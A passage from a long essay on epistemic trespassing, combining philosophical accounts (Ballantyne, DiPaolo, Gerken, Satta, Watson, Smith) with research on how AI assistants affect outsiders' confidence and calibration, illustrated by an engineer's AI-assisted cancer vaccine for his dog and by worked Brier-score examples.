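# AI assistance and overconfident reasoning outside one's own expertise

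## The question and the terms it needs

Experts engage in epistemic trespassing when they pass judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. They did this long before computers, but conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have made it easier. These systems give fluent answers to questions in almost any field within seconds, and an engineer or a historian can adopt such an answer and argue from it. Philosophers have asked when, if ever, experts may judge outside their own field. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how help from an AI system affects people's confidence and accuracy. Both bodies of work bear on whether such help leads experts to judge unfamiliar matters with more confidence than their accuracy warrants.

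Paul Conyngham, a technology entrepreneur in Sydney, learned in 2024 that his dog Rosie had cancer. He is an electrical and computing engineer with no medical background (Fortune, 2026). When chemotherapy and surgery failed, he turned to ChatGPT, which suggested immunotherapy and directed him to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales. Roberts, in *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer*, describes what he did next. He paid to have the tumour's DNA sequenced, then used ChatGPT to identify neoantigens, the altered proteins on a tumour that an immune system can learn to attack. He predicted their structures with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-modelling program. Pall Thordarson, a chemist at the university, made an mRNA vaccine from the design, and Rosie's vet gave it to her. Her biggest tumours shrank, and within a month she jumped a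 fence to chase a rabbit.

Much of this went well. An engineer found a line of treatment he would probably not have thought of, did the data analysis he was trained for, and took the result to people who could make and administer a vaccine. But he could draw the wrong conclusion from the outcome. Rosie received a second drug alongside the vaccine, an immune checkpoint inhibitor, which releases a brake on the immune system, and Thordarson told Roberts that it is hard to say which treatment did more. Steven Lin, an oncologist outside the project, added that mRNA vaccines that don't target anything in the tumour can also make tumours respond to such drugs. So an owner could see the tumours shrink and wrongly conclude that he had chosen the right neoantigens. Conyngham told a television interviewer that the team had "developed a cure", although some tumours remained. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam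 Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) pointed out that the two OpenAI executives promoted the story without mentioning that nobody had shown the vaccine to work.

### Fields, experts and outsiders

An assistant is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The term covers ChatGPT but not AlphaFold.

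In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) defines a field by its questions, so a field can be much narrower than an academic discipline. Choosing neoantigens for a dog's mast cell tumour, for example, could be a field. Expertise requires both enough relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably and enough skill to weigh that evidence well. A professorship does not confer this competence. Experts can also be wrong, as Isaac Newton was in many of his views despite being an expert in the physics of his day.

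When fields are defined this narrowly, a cardiologist who gives an opinion on a skin cancer may be trespassing, even though both subjects are medicine. Many questions also need evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One example is how to design Rosie's vaccine, which drew on genomics, immunology and data analysis. Conyngham was an expert only in data analysis.

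An outsider is anyone working on a question that needs expertise they do not have, whether or not they are an expert in something else. Trespassers are a minority of outsiders. Many experiments with AI assistants recruit members of the public, so their results show how outsiders behave. Applying those results to trespassers requires a further inference, because a surgeon or a physicist is used to being right and may carry that habit into other fields.

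Ballantyne also distinguishes investigating a question in another field from holding a confident opinion on it, and objects far more to the confident opinion. Conyngham's months of work with an assistant and two university scientists look like investigation, but a firm belief that his neoantigens had shrunk the tumours would be trespassing.

### The worry and the rival view

The worry about assistants can take the form of an argument with four premises:

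1. Assistants lead people to answer more questions outside their field.
2. What raises people's confidence there, such as fluent prose, is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.
3. Outsiders lack the knowledge to notice an assistant's errors.
4. Outsiders' confidence therefore exceeds their accuracy, and by more than it would without the assistant.

Anyone who accepts all four should expect assistants to produce more trespassing, and more overconfidence each time it happens.

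There is fair evidence that people using AI take on more outside their field. In a survey of its business customers, OpenAI (2025) found that 75% of users reported completing tasks they previously could not perform, and messages about coding rose by 36% among workers outside technical jobs. OpenAI sells the product, and workers may be doing these new tasks badly. But the premise is only that people attempt more, and their own reports are reasonable evidence of that. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, found something similar among researchers. They studied how 15 people whose projects crossed two fields, such as machine learning and virology, used ChatGPT over one to two weeks. The most common reason for using it was to navigate unfamiliar knowledge, mostly in the second field.

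Before the study began, 12 of the 15 researchers rated their confidence in their main field at 8 or more out of 10, but only 4 did so for the second field. It is mildly reassuring that they knew they were outsiders, though Hayati and colleagues did not measure whether the ratings rose after two weeks of fluent answers.

The sociologist Harry Collins and four co-authors wrote in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) that the fluency of language models gives a "powerful impression of professional authority". An experiment supports part of this claim. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in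 answers with short ones, and least confident when they saw only a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length is only one part of fluency, but assistants can easily produce long explanations.

The claim that outsiders cannot notice errors is plausible almost by definition, since noticing them takes evidence and skill that outsiders lack. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter by early-career geoscientists, warns that a geoscientist can now generate professional-looking cloud services without the expertise to evaluate the logic inside them. In the study by Hayati and colleagues, a machine-learning researcher new to virology described being "not a good verifier of the area". Hayati and colleagues call this an expertise paradox, because the assistant was most helpful where its users were least able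 to check it.

Steyvers and colleagues measured this difficulty in the multiple-choice part of their experiments, where participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed the answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. That 39% is below the two models' overall scores of 52% and 47%, so participants had some sense of where the model was weak, but their own answers were no better.

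The same result also supports the rival view that assistants are now often more accurate than the outsiders who consult them, so added confidence can be warranted. Someone who would get 40% of a field's questions right alone, but adopts the answers of an assistant that gets 90% right, ought to become much more confident in the answers. Even Collins and colleagues, who want the public to see more demonstrations of where language models fall short of experts, accept that the models' answers are likely to reflect mainstream science most of the time, because the mainstream dominates technical writing on the internet. The multiple-choice experiments used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which those models were unsure. Current assistants get most such questions right, which strengthens the rival view considerably.

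So the fourth premise does not follow from the other three. A person can be swayed by fluent prose and unable to spot errors, yet still be no more confident than they should be if the assistant is right often enough. Whether they become overconfident depends on whether their confidence rises more than their accuracy, which we can only learn by measuring both.

An assistant's average performance on test questions may overstate how well it answers the questions an outsider asks. Several participants told Hayati and colleagues that careful prompting shaped the answers they got, and writing a good prompt can take knowledge of the field. An oncologist asking about Rosie would have known to mention which other drugs she was taking.

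### Confidence in what?

A person who consults an assistant can be confident in the answer they end up with, in their own ability in the field, and in the assistant. Conyngham might have believed that this vaccine would work, come to think that he understood tumour immunology, or trusted ChatGPT's choice of neoantigens. Each kind of confidence could be well founded even if the others were not.

People report different levels of confidence in themselves and in an AI assistant when researchers ask. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment on how people check a language model's output. Participants who saw no information about the model's uncertainty rated their confidence in themselves at 4.25 on average and their confidence in the model at 3.58. Other participants saw the model's uncertainty marked in one of three ways, and self-confidence was higher than confidence in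 the model in each of those groups too. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple view that users are in awe of the model.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) separates a person's confidence in their own decision, the confidence an AI system displays, and the person's confidence in the final joint decision. It proposes that self-confidence drifts towards the confidence the AI displays. Koch's review of such work, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), reports that this happened in the paper's experiment and that the effect lasted after the AI system was gone. If a person's confidence in their skill changes while the skill stays the same, the match between the two must change. This may be the most worrying case for trespassing. Trust in an assistant's answer is limited to that answer, but a physicist who comes away more confident in her own grasp of economics takes that confidence into conversations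 without an assistant.

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three forms of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did, such as a student believing she got five of ten quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is rating oneself too high against others, as when she thinks she came top of a class in which half the students beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

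These do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their scores while believing they did worse than others. On easy tasks they underestimate their scores while believing they did better. Moore and Healy explain the pattern by supposing that people have only a rough sense of how they did, and combine it with what they expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × gut feeling afterwards

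where w lies between 0 and 1. Take someone who expects 5 out of 10 and gives the two equal weight. If the quiz is hard and she scores 3, her gut feeling will on average be 3 and her estimate 4, one point too high. If it is easy and she scores 9, the estimate will be 7, two points too low.

This matters for the claim that assistants widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. An assistant makes a hard quiz easier, so if people's expectations didn't change, the gap should shrink or even reverse. If people in an experiment still overestimate themselves with an assistant's help, the result needs another explanation. An obvious one is that having the assistant raises their expectations of themselves.

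### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Overconfidence is measured as average stated confidence minus accuracy, when the result is above zero. Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Moore and Healy point out that confidence stated question by question mixes overestimation with overprecision, because being too sure of an answer also means expecting too high a score on it. Most studies of assistants have people state their confidence in each answer or guess their total score, and neither method measures how people think they compare with others.

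Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that level of confidence. In Koch's example, a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right on about 70% of them. Steyvers and colleagues measured miscalibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging those differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A large result can therefore come from either underconfidence or overconfidence, though in the multiple-choice experiments it came mainly from overconfidence.

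Discrimination means being more confident in one's correct answers than in the wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 on the same task. These probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, but participants picked up little of that information from the explanations.

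A person can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives an example of perfect discrimination with terrible calibration, in which someone's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones but is still 99% on the wrong ones. The opposite case is more common in practice. Someone who gets 14 of 20 questions right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which six are wrong.

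Assistants also have trouble telling when they are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' confidence signals typically score between 0.70 and 0.85 for discrimination, or how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones, on realistic factual questions. In a simulation at 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time could cut its errors to 5% only by withholding 52% of its correct answers. An outsider who counts on the assistant to flag its own mistakes is relying on a signal of about that quality.

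The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. For each answer, take the stated confidence as a fraction, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero requires 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whether their answers are right or wrong.

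In an invented example, a person answers 20 questions outside their field alone, then 20 similar questions with an assistant. Alone, they get 8 right and state 45% confidence in every answer. With the assistant, they get 14 right and state 90% confidence in every answer.

| | Alone | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Stated confidence | 45% | 90% |
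| Overconfidence | 5 points | 20 points |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.25 |

Without the assistant, each of the 8 right answers contributes (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 and each of the 12 wrong ones 0.45² = 0.2025, for an average of 0.2425. With the assistant, each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.25, the same as reporting 50% confidence every time. By this score, the confidence reports became slightly less informative even though accuracy rose by 30 points.

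Stating a lower confidence would easily undo most of the damage to the score. If the person had stated 70% with the assistant, the score would have been 0.21, and any figure from 70% to about 88% would have been better than the unaided score. Using the assistant justified a large rise in confidence, but not one this large.

Discrimination would have helped more. If the person had put 85% on the 14 right answers and 35% on the 6 wrong ones, average confidence would still be 70%, but the Brier score would fall to about 0.05. Someone who must act on all 20 answers is better off with 14 right than 8, however confident they feel. But if they can take only a few of the answers to a specialist, having 90% confidence in every answer doesn't help them choose which ones to take.

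## Philosophical accounts of judging outside one's field

People deciding what to believe about an unfamiliar question can't calculate a Brier score, because they don't have the correct answers, but they often know that the question is outside their field. Philosophers disagree about how much that knowledge should lower a person's confidence. They also disagree about whether holding a confident opinion outside one's field is a fault in itself, or only when the person passes it on to people who will trust it.

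### From Pauling to free will

Ballantyne opens with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and concluded that the doses had no such effects. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin tablets paid for his campaign against it.

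Ballantyne's other cases are less clear-cut. The biologist Richard Dawkins writes about religion, and philosophers of religion complain that he attacks straw men. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has called philosophy "useless," but Ballantyne thinks he misunderstands what it is. Reviewers faulted the philosopher Colin McGinn's book about disgust for ignoring the scientific research on the subject. Experiments counted against Pauling, but the case against these three rests largely on the judgment of people who know the field they entered. Anyone accused of trespassing can always answer that the question belongs to their own field, as McGinn did.

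Famous trespassers are easy to spot, but Ballantyne thinks less obvious trespassing may be common and sometimes more dangerous. It happens mainly on hybridized questions, where experts can go beyond their expertise without noticing.

A question can even become hybridized without any change in how its experts work. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers tested theories of free will mostly against thought experiments. Then neuroscientists reported unconscious brain activity that precedes apparently free choices, and experimental philosophers began to study what influences people's intuitions about the thought experiments. A philosopher who was an expert on free will in 1975 could therefore be trespassing today just by giving the same answer with the same confidence.

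Experts can fall short on a hybridized question because they lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A philosopher might be able to evaluate brain-imaging research but not have read the studies that bear on free will. Or she might have read all of them but be unable to tell a sound design from a poor one.

### A reason to be less sure

Ballantyne's central principle concerns experts who notice such a shortfall in themselves. If an expert in one field accepts a claim, but recognizes that she lacks another field's evidence about it or the skills to weigh that evidence, she has a reason to reduce her confidence in the claim unless she has reason to accept a defence. Ballantyne defines a defence as a reason to think that she broke no norm of good judgment by accepting the claim.

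A philosopher might judge that nobody has free will while knowing that neuroscience and psychology contain relevant evidence, and that she is at best a novice in both. She might also see that answering without this evidence isn't a reliable or responsible way to reach a view. She would then appear to have broken a norm of good judgment, and ought to be less sure.

The philosopher has learned from this reasoning only about how she formed her belief, not about whether people have free will. Philosophers call such evidence higher-order evidence. Similarly, someone who adds up a long column of figures and then finds that she has a high fever should trust her total less, even though the fever is no sign that the true total is higher or lower.

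DiPaolo, in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, describes higher-order defeat as losing justification for a belief after receiving evidence that the belief came from a cognitive malfunction. The fever example fits that description better than trespassing does, since a trespasser's mind may be working perfectly well with too little information. Ballantyne uses the idea more broadly, to cover any sign that a belief was formed in an unreliable or irresponsible way.

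Ballantyne thinks ignoring evidence is often reasonable, so the philosopher need not be less sure merely because she has ignored evidence that might have changed her mind. He imagines a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine problem, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. The mechanic runs the quick test and finds no problem. She can reasonably stop there because she knows the test is reliable, even though she has no idea what the long test would show.

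An expert who reasonably thought her own field's methods were sufficient would be like the mechanic. The reflective trespasser can't reasonably think this, because she knows that the question needs resources from two fields. She is more like a mechanic who runs the quick test and then learns that, on this model of engine, it is reliable only when combined with the long one.

The argument therefore depends on whether the expert recognizes that the question is hybridized. The principle doesn't apply to an expert who sincerely believes that her own field is enough, even if she is wrong. Ballantyne expects many trespassers to be wrong in this way because they lack the knowledge that would reveal their mistakes.

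Ballantyne also leaves open how far confidence should fall. The principle is about justification, so it does not imply that every trespasser is overconfident in the measured sense. An outsider who puts 60% on her answers and is right 60% of the time may already have allowed for what she doesn't know. If she then reads Ballantyne and drops to 40%, she becomes underconfident. A person who recognizes that she is trespassing should also give a lot of weight to any good evidence about her own accuracy.

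### Three defences

The principle would demand little of trespassers if defences were easy to find. Ballantyne considers three and argues that they seldom help:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on my view.
- My own field's evidence conclusively establishes my view.
- My own field's skills transfer to the other field.

An expert can sometimes justify ignoring another field's evidence because it is irrelevant. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he doesn't think these provide a reliable way to establish astrological claims, so he feels free to dismiss them. An expert could also ignore another field's evidence if she knew that it could only support her view. A philosopher who denies free will might suppose this about brain science, but she will seldom be entitled to, because evidence on interdisciplinary questions usually supports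 several competing answers.

Outsiders are also badly placed to judge that a field is worthless. Ballantyne reports that many philosophers from distant subfields have told him that the Gettier problem, a well-known puzzle in his own subfield about how to define knowledge, is a waste of time. To find out whether a field is worthless, an expert must either rely on people who know it or learn it herself, in which case she is no longer trespassing. Pauling's accusations of fraud and carelessness were a version of the claim that a field is worthless. Anyone losing an argument with specialists can make similar accusations.

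Conclusive evidence would also excuse a trespasser. Ballantyne objects that hybridized questions are usually the subject of long and contentious debate, which is hard to explain if someone already has conclusive evidence. A trespasser might reply that the specialists have built careers on the opposite view, or have never read the argument, but she would need evidence of this beyond the fact that they disagree with her.

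Ballantyne expects the appeal to transferable skills to be among the most common defences of judging outside one's field. He cites Dawkins, who has suggested that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him would lack. Tyson may likewise believe that scientific training teaches critical thinking, and that philosophy needs nothing more. Even if an expert's skills transfer, they don't give her the other field's evidence, so she needs a separate reason to think she has enough of it.

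She also needs a reason to think that her skills have transferred. Experiments suggest that skills often don't carry over to unfamiliar problems, and a trespasser has no track record in the new field to show that hers have. Ballantyne compares her to a classical pianist who claims he can play bebop like Oscar Peterson without having studied jazz. Listeners would reasonably want to hear him play before believing him.

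General habits of good thinking don't remove the difficulty, because using them takes background knowledge. A physicist who sees reported infections fall in the last week of December may sincerely look for other explanations without thinking of laboratories closed for the holidays, which an epidemiologist would think of at once.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more generous to outsiders, arguing that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they think trespassing is justified only if the trespasser also has a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. Deferring here means taking other people's opinions, and the shape of their debates, very seriously while deliberating. This requirement is sensible but demanding. A statistician could check every calculation in a nutrition paper without knowing that specialists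 had stopped trusting its way of measuring diet.

### Learning the field or answering less

When no defence applies, Ballantyne recommends that experts either gain the missing expertise or hold confident answers only to questions their own field can settle. When scientists claimed to have discovered that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to understand its bearing on the debate. Ballantyne says that most philosophers and scientists who write on free will have not done the equivalent.

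Switching to a narrower question takes less work, but finding one narrow enough can be hard. A metaphysician might stop judging whether people are free, and judge only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, roughly the view that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Even this question, which looks like pure metaphysics, involves other fields. Experimental philosophers now study the intuitions that the debate relies on, and what counts as a law of nature is a question for philosophers of science.

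The philosopher could instead make her claim conditional, arguing that a certain conclusion about freedom follows if neuroscientists establish a certain finding, without judging whether they have. Ballantyne treats such conditional claims as part of the expert's own field. Similarly, a physicist can say how quickly cases will double in an epidemic if each infected person infects two others, but she trespasses if she adds, from her own assessment, that each person will infect two others.

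Neither remedy forbids research in another field, since Ballantyne objects to holding confident opinions there, not to investigating. Research doesn't require much belief in the idea being tested. A scientist can spend years on an idea that she gives a one-in-ten chance of being true, and many good ideas from outsiders must begin that way. Ballantyne even suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions, though he recommends working with a colleague from the other field who can test the answer.

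### What trespassers owe their listeners

DiPaolo (2022) locates the fault elsewhere. He argues that an account of what is wrong with trespassing should apply even to people who never acknowledge that they are doing it, and that their being experts should be part of the explanation. Ballantyne's principle has trouble with both requirements. It gives a reason for modesty only to experts who recognize that they fall short, which Pauling apparently never did. And an amateur who knows that he lacks the evidence has the same reason to lower his confidence as a Nobel laureate, so the laureate's expertise isn't part of the explanation.

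DiPaolo's own answer is that trespassing is an abuse of expert authority that neglects the vulnerability of novices. Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, explains that a novice can't evaluate an expert's reasons and so has to rely on the expert's standing. This trust is reasonable inside the expert's field, but the novice may be unable to tell when the expert has left it. People had excellent grounds for believing Pauling about chemistry but no easy way to see that those grounds didn't extend to vitamin C.

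The same account explains why some cases seem harmless. Watson, who agrees with DiPaolo here, gives the example of an uncle or cousin who lectures the family about politics and may well be an engineer or a physician. Nobody worries much, because he isn't using his professional standing to win the argument, and his relatives know him too well to be swayed by it.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) describes a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken for experts who speak outside their field. If listeners are likely to take what they say for expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, the experts should qualify it to show that it isn't. In one of Gerken's examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming, and she answers a question about its effects on marine life. She specializes in the composition of the atmosphere, so she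 could have begun by saying that the subject was outside her expertise.

Gerken thinks it is morally problematic to put people in a situation where they will struggle to form true beliefs if one could easily have avoided it. The meteorologist can easily add a short disclaimer, which gives her viewers higher-order evidence they would otherwise lack. The danger is smaller among colleagues, since they usually know who is expert in what. Gerken argues in *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) that testimony outside one's expertise can seriously hamper collaborators' work but can also benefit it.

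Satta points out that the guideline is ambiguous. It could mean that a disclaimer makes the trespass permissible, or only that someone who trespasses anyway should at least give a disclaimer, much as a hit-and-run driver should at least call for help while driving away. For expert witnesses in court, Satta rejects the first reading and finds the second largely irrelevant. He argues that they should not make any claim outside their expertise that would normally require a qualified expert, even with a disclaimer.

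His main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat twice in a guard's face during an escape attempt in 1988. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas requires an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV. The court had admitted four people as experts on HIV. Paul Cameron, a psychologist with no medical training, testified that most experts agreed there had been about ten cases of transmission through saliva. Lorraine Day, an orthopaedic surgeon, also said there were documented cases. Mark Dowell, an infectious-disease physician, put the possibility at "low but certainly not zero".

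Richard Pollard, who directed a virology laboratory and ran an HIV research programme, testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown transmission of the virus through saliva. A Texas appeals court upheld the conviction on the grounds that the jury had chosen to believe the witnesses who said it was possible.

Satta gives two reasons why disclaimers would not solve this problem. First, jurors sit through hours of testimony, and will more easily remember that someone was an expert witness than which of her statements she qualified. Second, a judge is supposed to admit such testimony only from a qualified expert, so when a witness disclaims expertise and then continues, jurors have conflicting evidence about whether she is an expert on the matter. Television has no comparable rule, which is why Satta thinks Gerken's advice may suit the meteorologist.

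The Weeks trial gives this argument some support. Day admitted that she had no formal training in infectious diseases, which is close to the disclaimer Gerken wants, and the jury still convicted. But we can't tell how much her testimony mattered, especially because Dowell, who did specialize in infectious diseases, also left the possibility open.

Courts can also expose trespassing through cross-examination. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) analyse it as a practice whose main goal is the higher-order defeat of a witness's testimony, which means giving reasons to doubt that the testimony is reliable. A lawyer does this by asking a surgeon where she studied virology, and Satta urges opposing lawyers to pursue such questioning vigorously.

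### A physicist who tells nobody

Suppose a physicist fits a curve to the daily case counts in the first weeks of an epidemic. She becomes 95% sure that infections will peak within two weeks, and she tells nobody.

On Ballantyne's account, her silence doesn't affect whether she should be so sure. If she recognizes that a forecast also takes knowledge of testing, reporting and people's behaviour, she has a reason to lower her confidence. Her skill in fitting curves may well transfer, but it won't supply the missing evidence. If she doesn't recognize the shortfall, the principle gives her no such reason. Ballantyne can still criticize her, because he also holds that it is bad for trespassers when their beliefs don't meet the standards for rational belief, and that they need luck to reach the truth. But this criticism would apply equally to a plumber who fitted the same curve.

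On DiPaolo's account, there seems to be no abuse of authority here, since the physicist has exercised none and no novice depends on her. He might readily accept this result and say that she has made an ordinary mistake. His account has more difficulty with the fact that a private opinion can still affect other people. If she visits her elderly parents because she is sure that the danger is nearly over, she puts them at risk without using her authority as a physicist.

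Gerken's guideline covers only testimony, so it doesn't apply to the physicist until she speaks, and Satta's principle covers only witnesses in court. But Satta does count her as a trespasser. He thinks trespassing is, at its core, relying on oneself to reach a conclusion in a field where one lacks the basis for doing so. Accepting someone else's testimony doesn't count, in his view, so the physicist would not be trespassing if she believed the forecast because an epidemiologist had told her, however sure she was.

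These accounts conflict less than they seem to. DiPaolo, Gerken and Satta are mainly concerned with what an expert owes to people who might believe her, and Ballantyne mainly with how confident she is entitled to be. Ballantyne's concern comes first in judging whether someone's confidence exceeds their accuracy. If epidemiologists would correctly put the chance of a peak within the fortnight at 50%, the physicist is 45 points too confident whether or not she publishes her forecast. If she publishes it, others may make the same mistake.

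### Who gets to say that someone is trespassing?

Noah Smith (2021), in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that the concept of epistemic trespassing favours whoever already occupies a field. By then, Dawkins had spent at least a decade working mainly on religion. Smith asks what entitles philosophers of religion, rather than clergy or sociologists, to call Dawkins a trespasser. He argues that members of expert communities largely certify one another, and that they sometimes certify "epistemic squatters", people who lack the knowledge they claim to have.

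One of Smith's examples is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics. He says its members spent decades building models that bore little resemblance to reality, while promoting each other's work and winning Nobel Prizes. Other economists had refuted the models for years, but the school stayed dominant until critics such as Paul Krugman made the case to the public. Freshwater economists would dispute this account. If Smith is right, he has answered the question that Ballantyne puts to people who claim conclusive evidence, by showing that a debate can continue long after someone has settled it because the losing side has prestige to protect.

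The best reply is that expertise, as Ballantyne defines it, depends on evidence and skill, not on colleagues' admiration. Squatters are therefore not experts by his definition. An outsider who can show that their methods don't work is entitled to use the irrelevance defence against them, as Ballantyne is against astrologers. Smith's best examples fit this reply. He says the people who exposed the freshwater school were mostly scholars in adjacent fields, and Krugman is an economist. Such critics already had much of the evidence and skill they needed.

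This reply defends the concept of trespassing, but people can still misuse it, and an accusation of trespassing is often part of a turf war. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long and What Can That Teach Us?* (2022), an article about breast-cancer screening, makes this accusation against the panels that wrote Canadian guidelines for primary care. Kidney specialists chaired the breast-screening panel in 2011 and 2018, and the guideline teams had no breast surgeon, radiologist or oncologist.

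How damning that is depends on which skills the question requires. Deciding whom to screen takes knowledge of breast cancer and mammograms, but also skill in weighing large clinical trials, which a kidney specialist might have and a radiologist might lack. This makes it a hybridized question, so a panel of radiologists could be trespassing too. People in such a dispute tend to disagree about which skills count, and each side has an interest in the answer.

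A field's name can be too broad to show whether someone is judging outside their expertise. An article from McGill University describes how critics accused Eric Feigl-Ding of trespassing when he commented on COVID-19. He has a doctorate in epidemiology, but his research before the pandemic was more about food than viruses. Whether he counts as an insider therefore depends on whether the field is epidemiology or the spread of infectious disease. Under Ballantyne's definition the narrower field matters, but Feigl-Ding could have learned enough since then to count as an insider there too.

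Watson argues that fields overlap, and that experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that competence in their own gives them competence there. This test is a better guide to who has authority than job titles are. In one of his examples, an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the haematologist in charge of the patient rejects the advice. She is right to cross into oncology here, because she knows that a transplant requires adequate nutrition and that this patient's body can't absorb it. A hospital lawyer can likewise speak with authority about the legal criteria for brain death, which appear in policies she helps to draft, but not about the settings on a ventilator.

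Ballantyne could accept most of these examples, since an expert who has enough evidence and skill for a question isn't trespassing on it. But Ballantyne presumes that crossing into another field needs a defence, while Watson would normally welcome it. Watson's approach suits people who share a patient or a building project, because their colleagues can correct them. It is less helpful to the physicist with her epidemic curve, who is working alone with nobody to correct her. Her mathematics overlaps with an epidemiologist's, so she could fairly point out an error in an equation, but the overlap doesn't extend to how a health service counts cases.

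Smith also complains that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of trespassing. Outsiders have made breakthroughs, and Smith mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's work in economics. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some significant scientific discoveries would not have happened without trespassers. Smith quotes business researchers who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters why workers avoid uncomfortable safety gear and what to do about it. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other fields than for its own.

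Such examples support letting outsiders contribute, but they don't justify outsiders' confidence, since a novel idea may be a bad one. Watson describes how the drug maker Eli Lilly started a company, InnoCentive, which posted online 21 problems that Lilly's chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders solved a little over a third of them, which is impressive, but most remained unsolved. The arrangement worked because experts reviewed the suggestions, so nobody had to rely on how confident an outsider felt.

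We also can't learn how often outsiders are right from lists of brilliant outsiders or from Ballantyne's list of foolish ones. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, left open how often people trespass and whether they do so "out of wisdom or its opposite".

Smith's hardest example for Ballantyne is the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued early in the COVID-19 pandemic that health agencies were wrong about masks. The agencies later changed their advice. If she had lowered her confidence out of respect for their expertise, she might have written a more tentative article, or none. Ballantyne can reply that one success doesn't show that her method was reliable, and Smith concedes that other outsiders were spreading dangerous nonsense about vaccines in the same period. Still, when specialists are wrong, modesty can keep outsiders from correcting them, and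 Ballantyne says little about this problem.

Readers who had to choose between Tufekci and the agencies were hardly better placed. Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople who try to judge which of two disagreeing experts to trust do something close to trespassing, because they lack the expertise to apply the usual tests. For instance, they cannot easily tell which expert is more compromised by financial interests. Watson suggests asking several experts from neighbouring fields who feel free to disagree with each other. But he accepts that this helps little with a new problem such as the coronavirus in 2020, when the specialists themselves were unsure. Outsiders then have less reason to defer, but also less evidence for a confident opinion of their own.

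## How expertise in one field affects confidence in another

A physicist who has been right about physics for twenty years might be unusually careful in economics because she knows how much work it takes to understand a subject, or she might be careless because she is used to trusting her first impressions. Ballantyne's reply to the defence that skills transfer between fields requires only that she can't assume hers do, so it doesn't establish which way experts usually err.

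Most psychological research on this question has tested either whether skills carry over to new problems or whether experts overrate what they know. Very few studies have given experts and non-experts the same questions from a field unfamiliar to both groups and recorded both accuracy and confidence.

### When skills carry over

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying old learning in a new situation. Near transfer occurs between very similar situations, as when a student who has practised a type of sum at home meets it in an exam. Far transfer occurs between situations that seem to have little in common, as when a chess player applies a principle of strategy to running a business.

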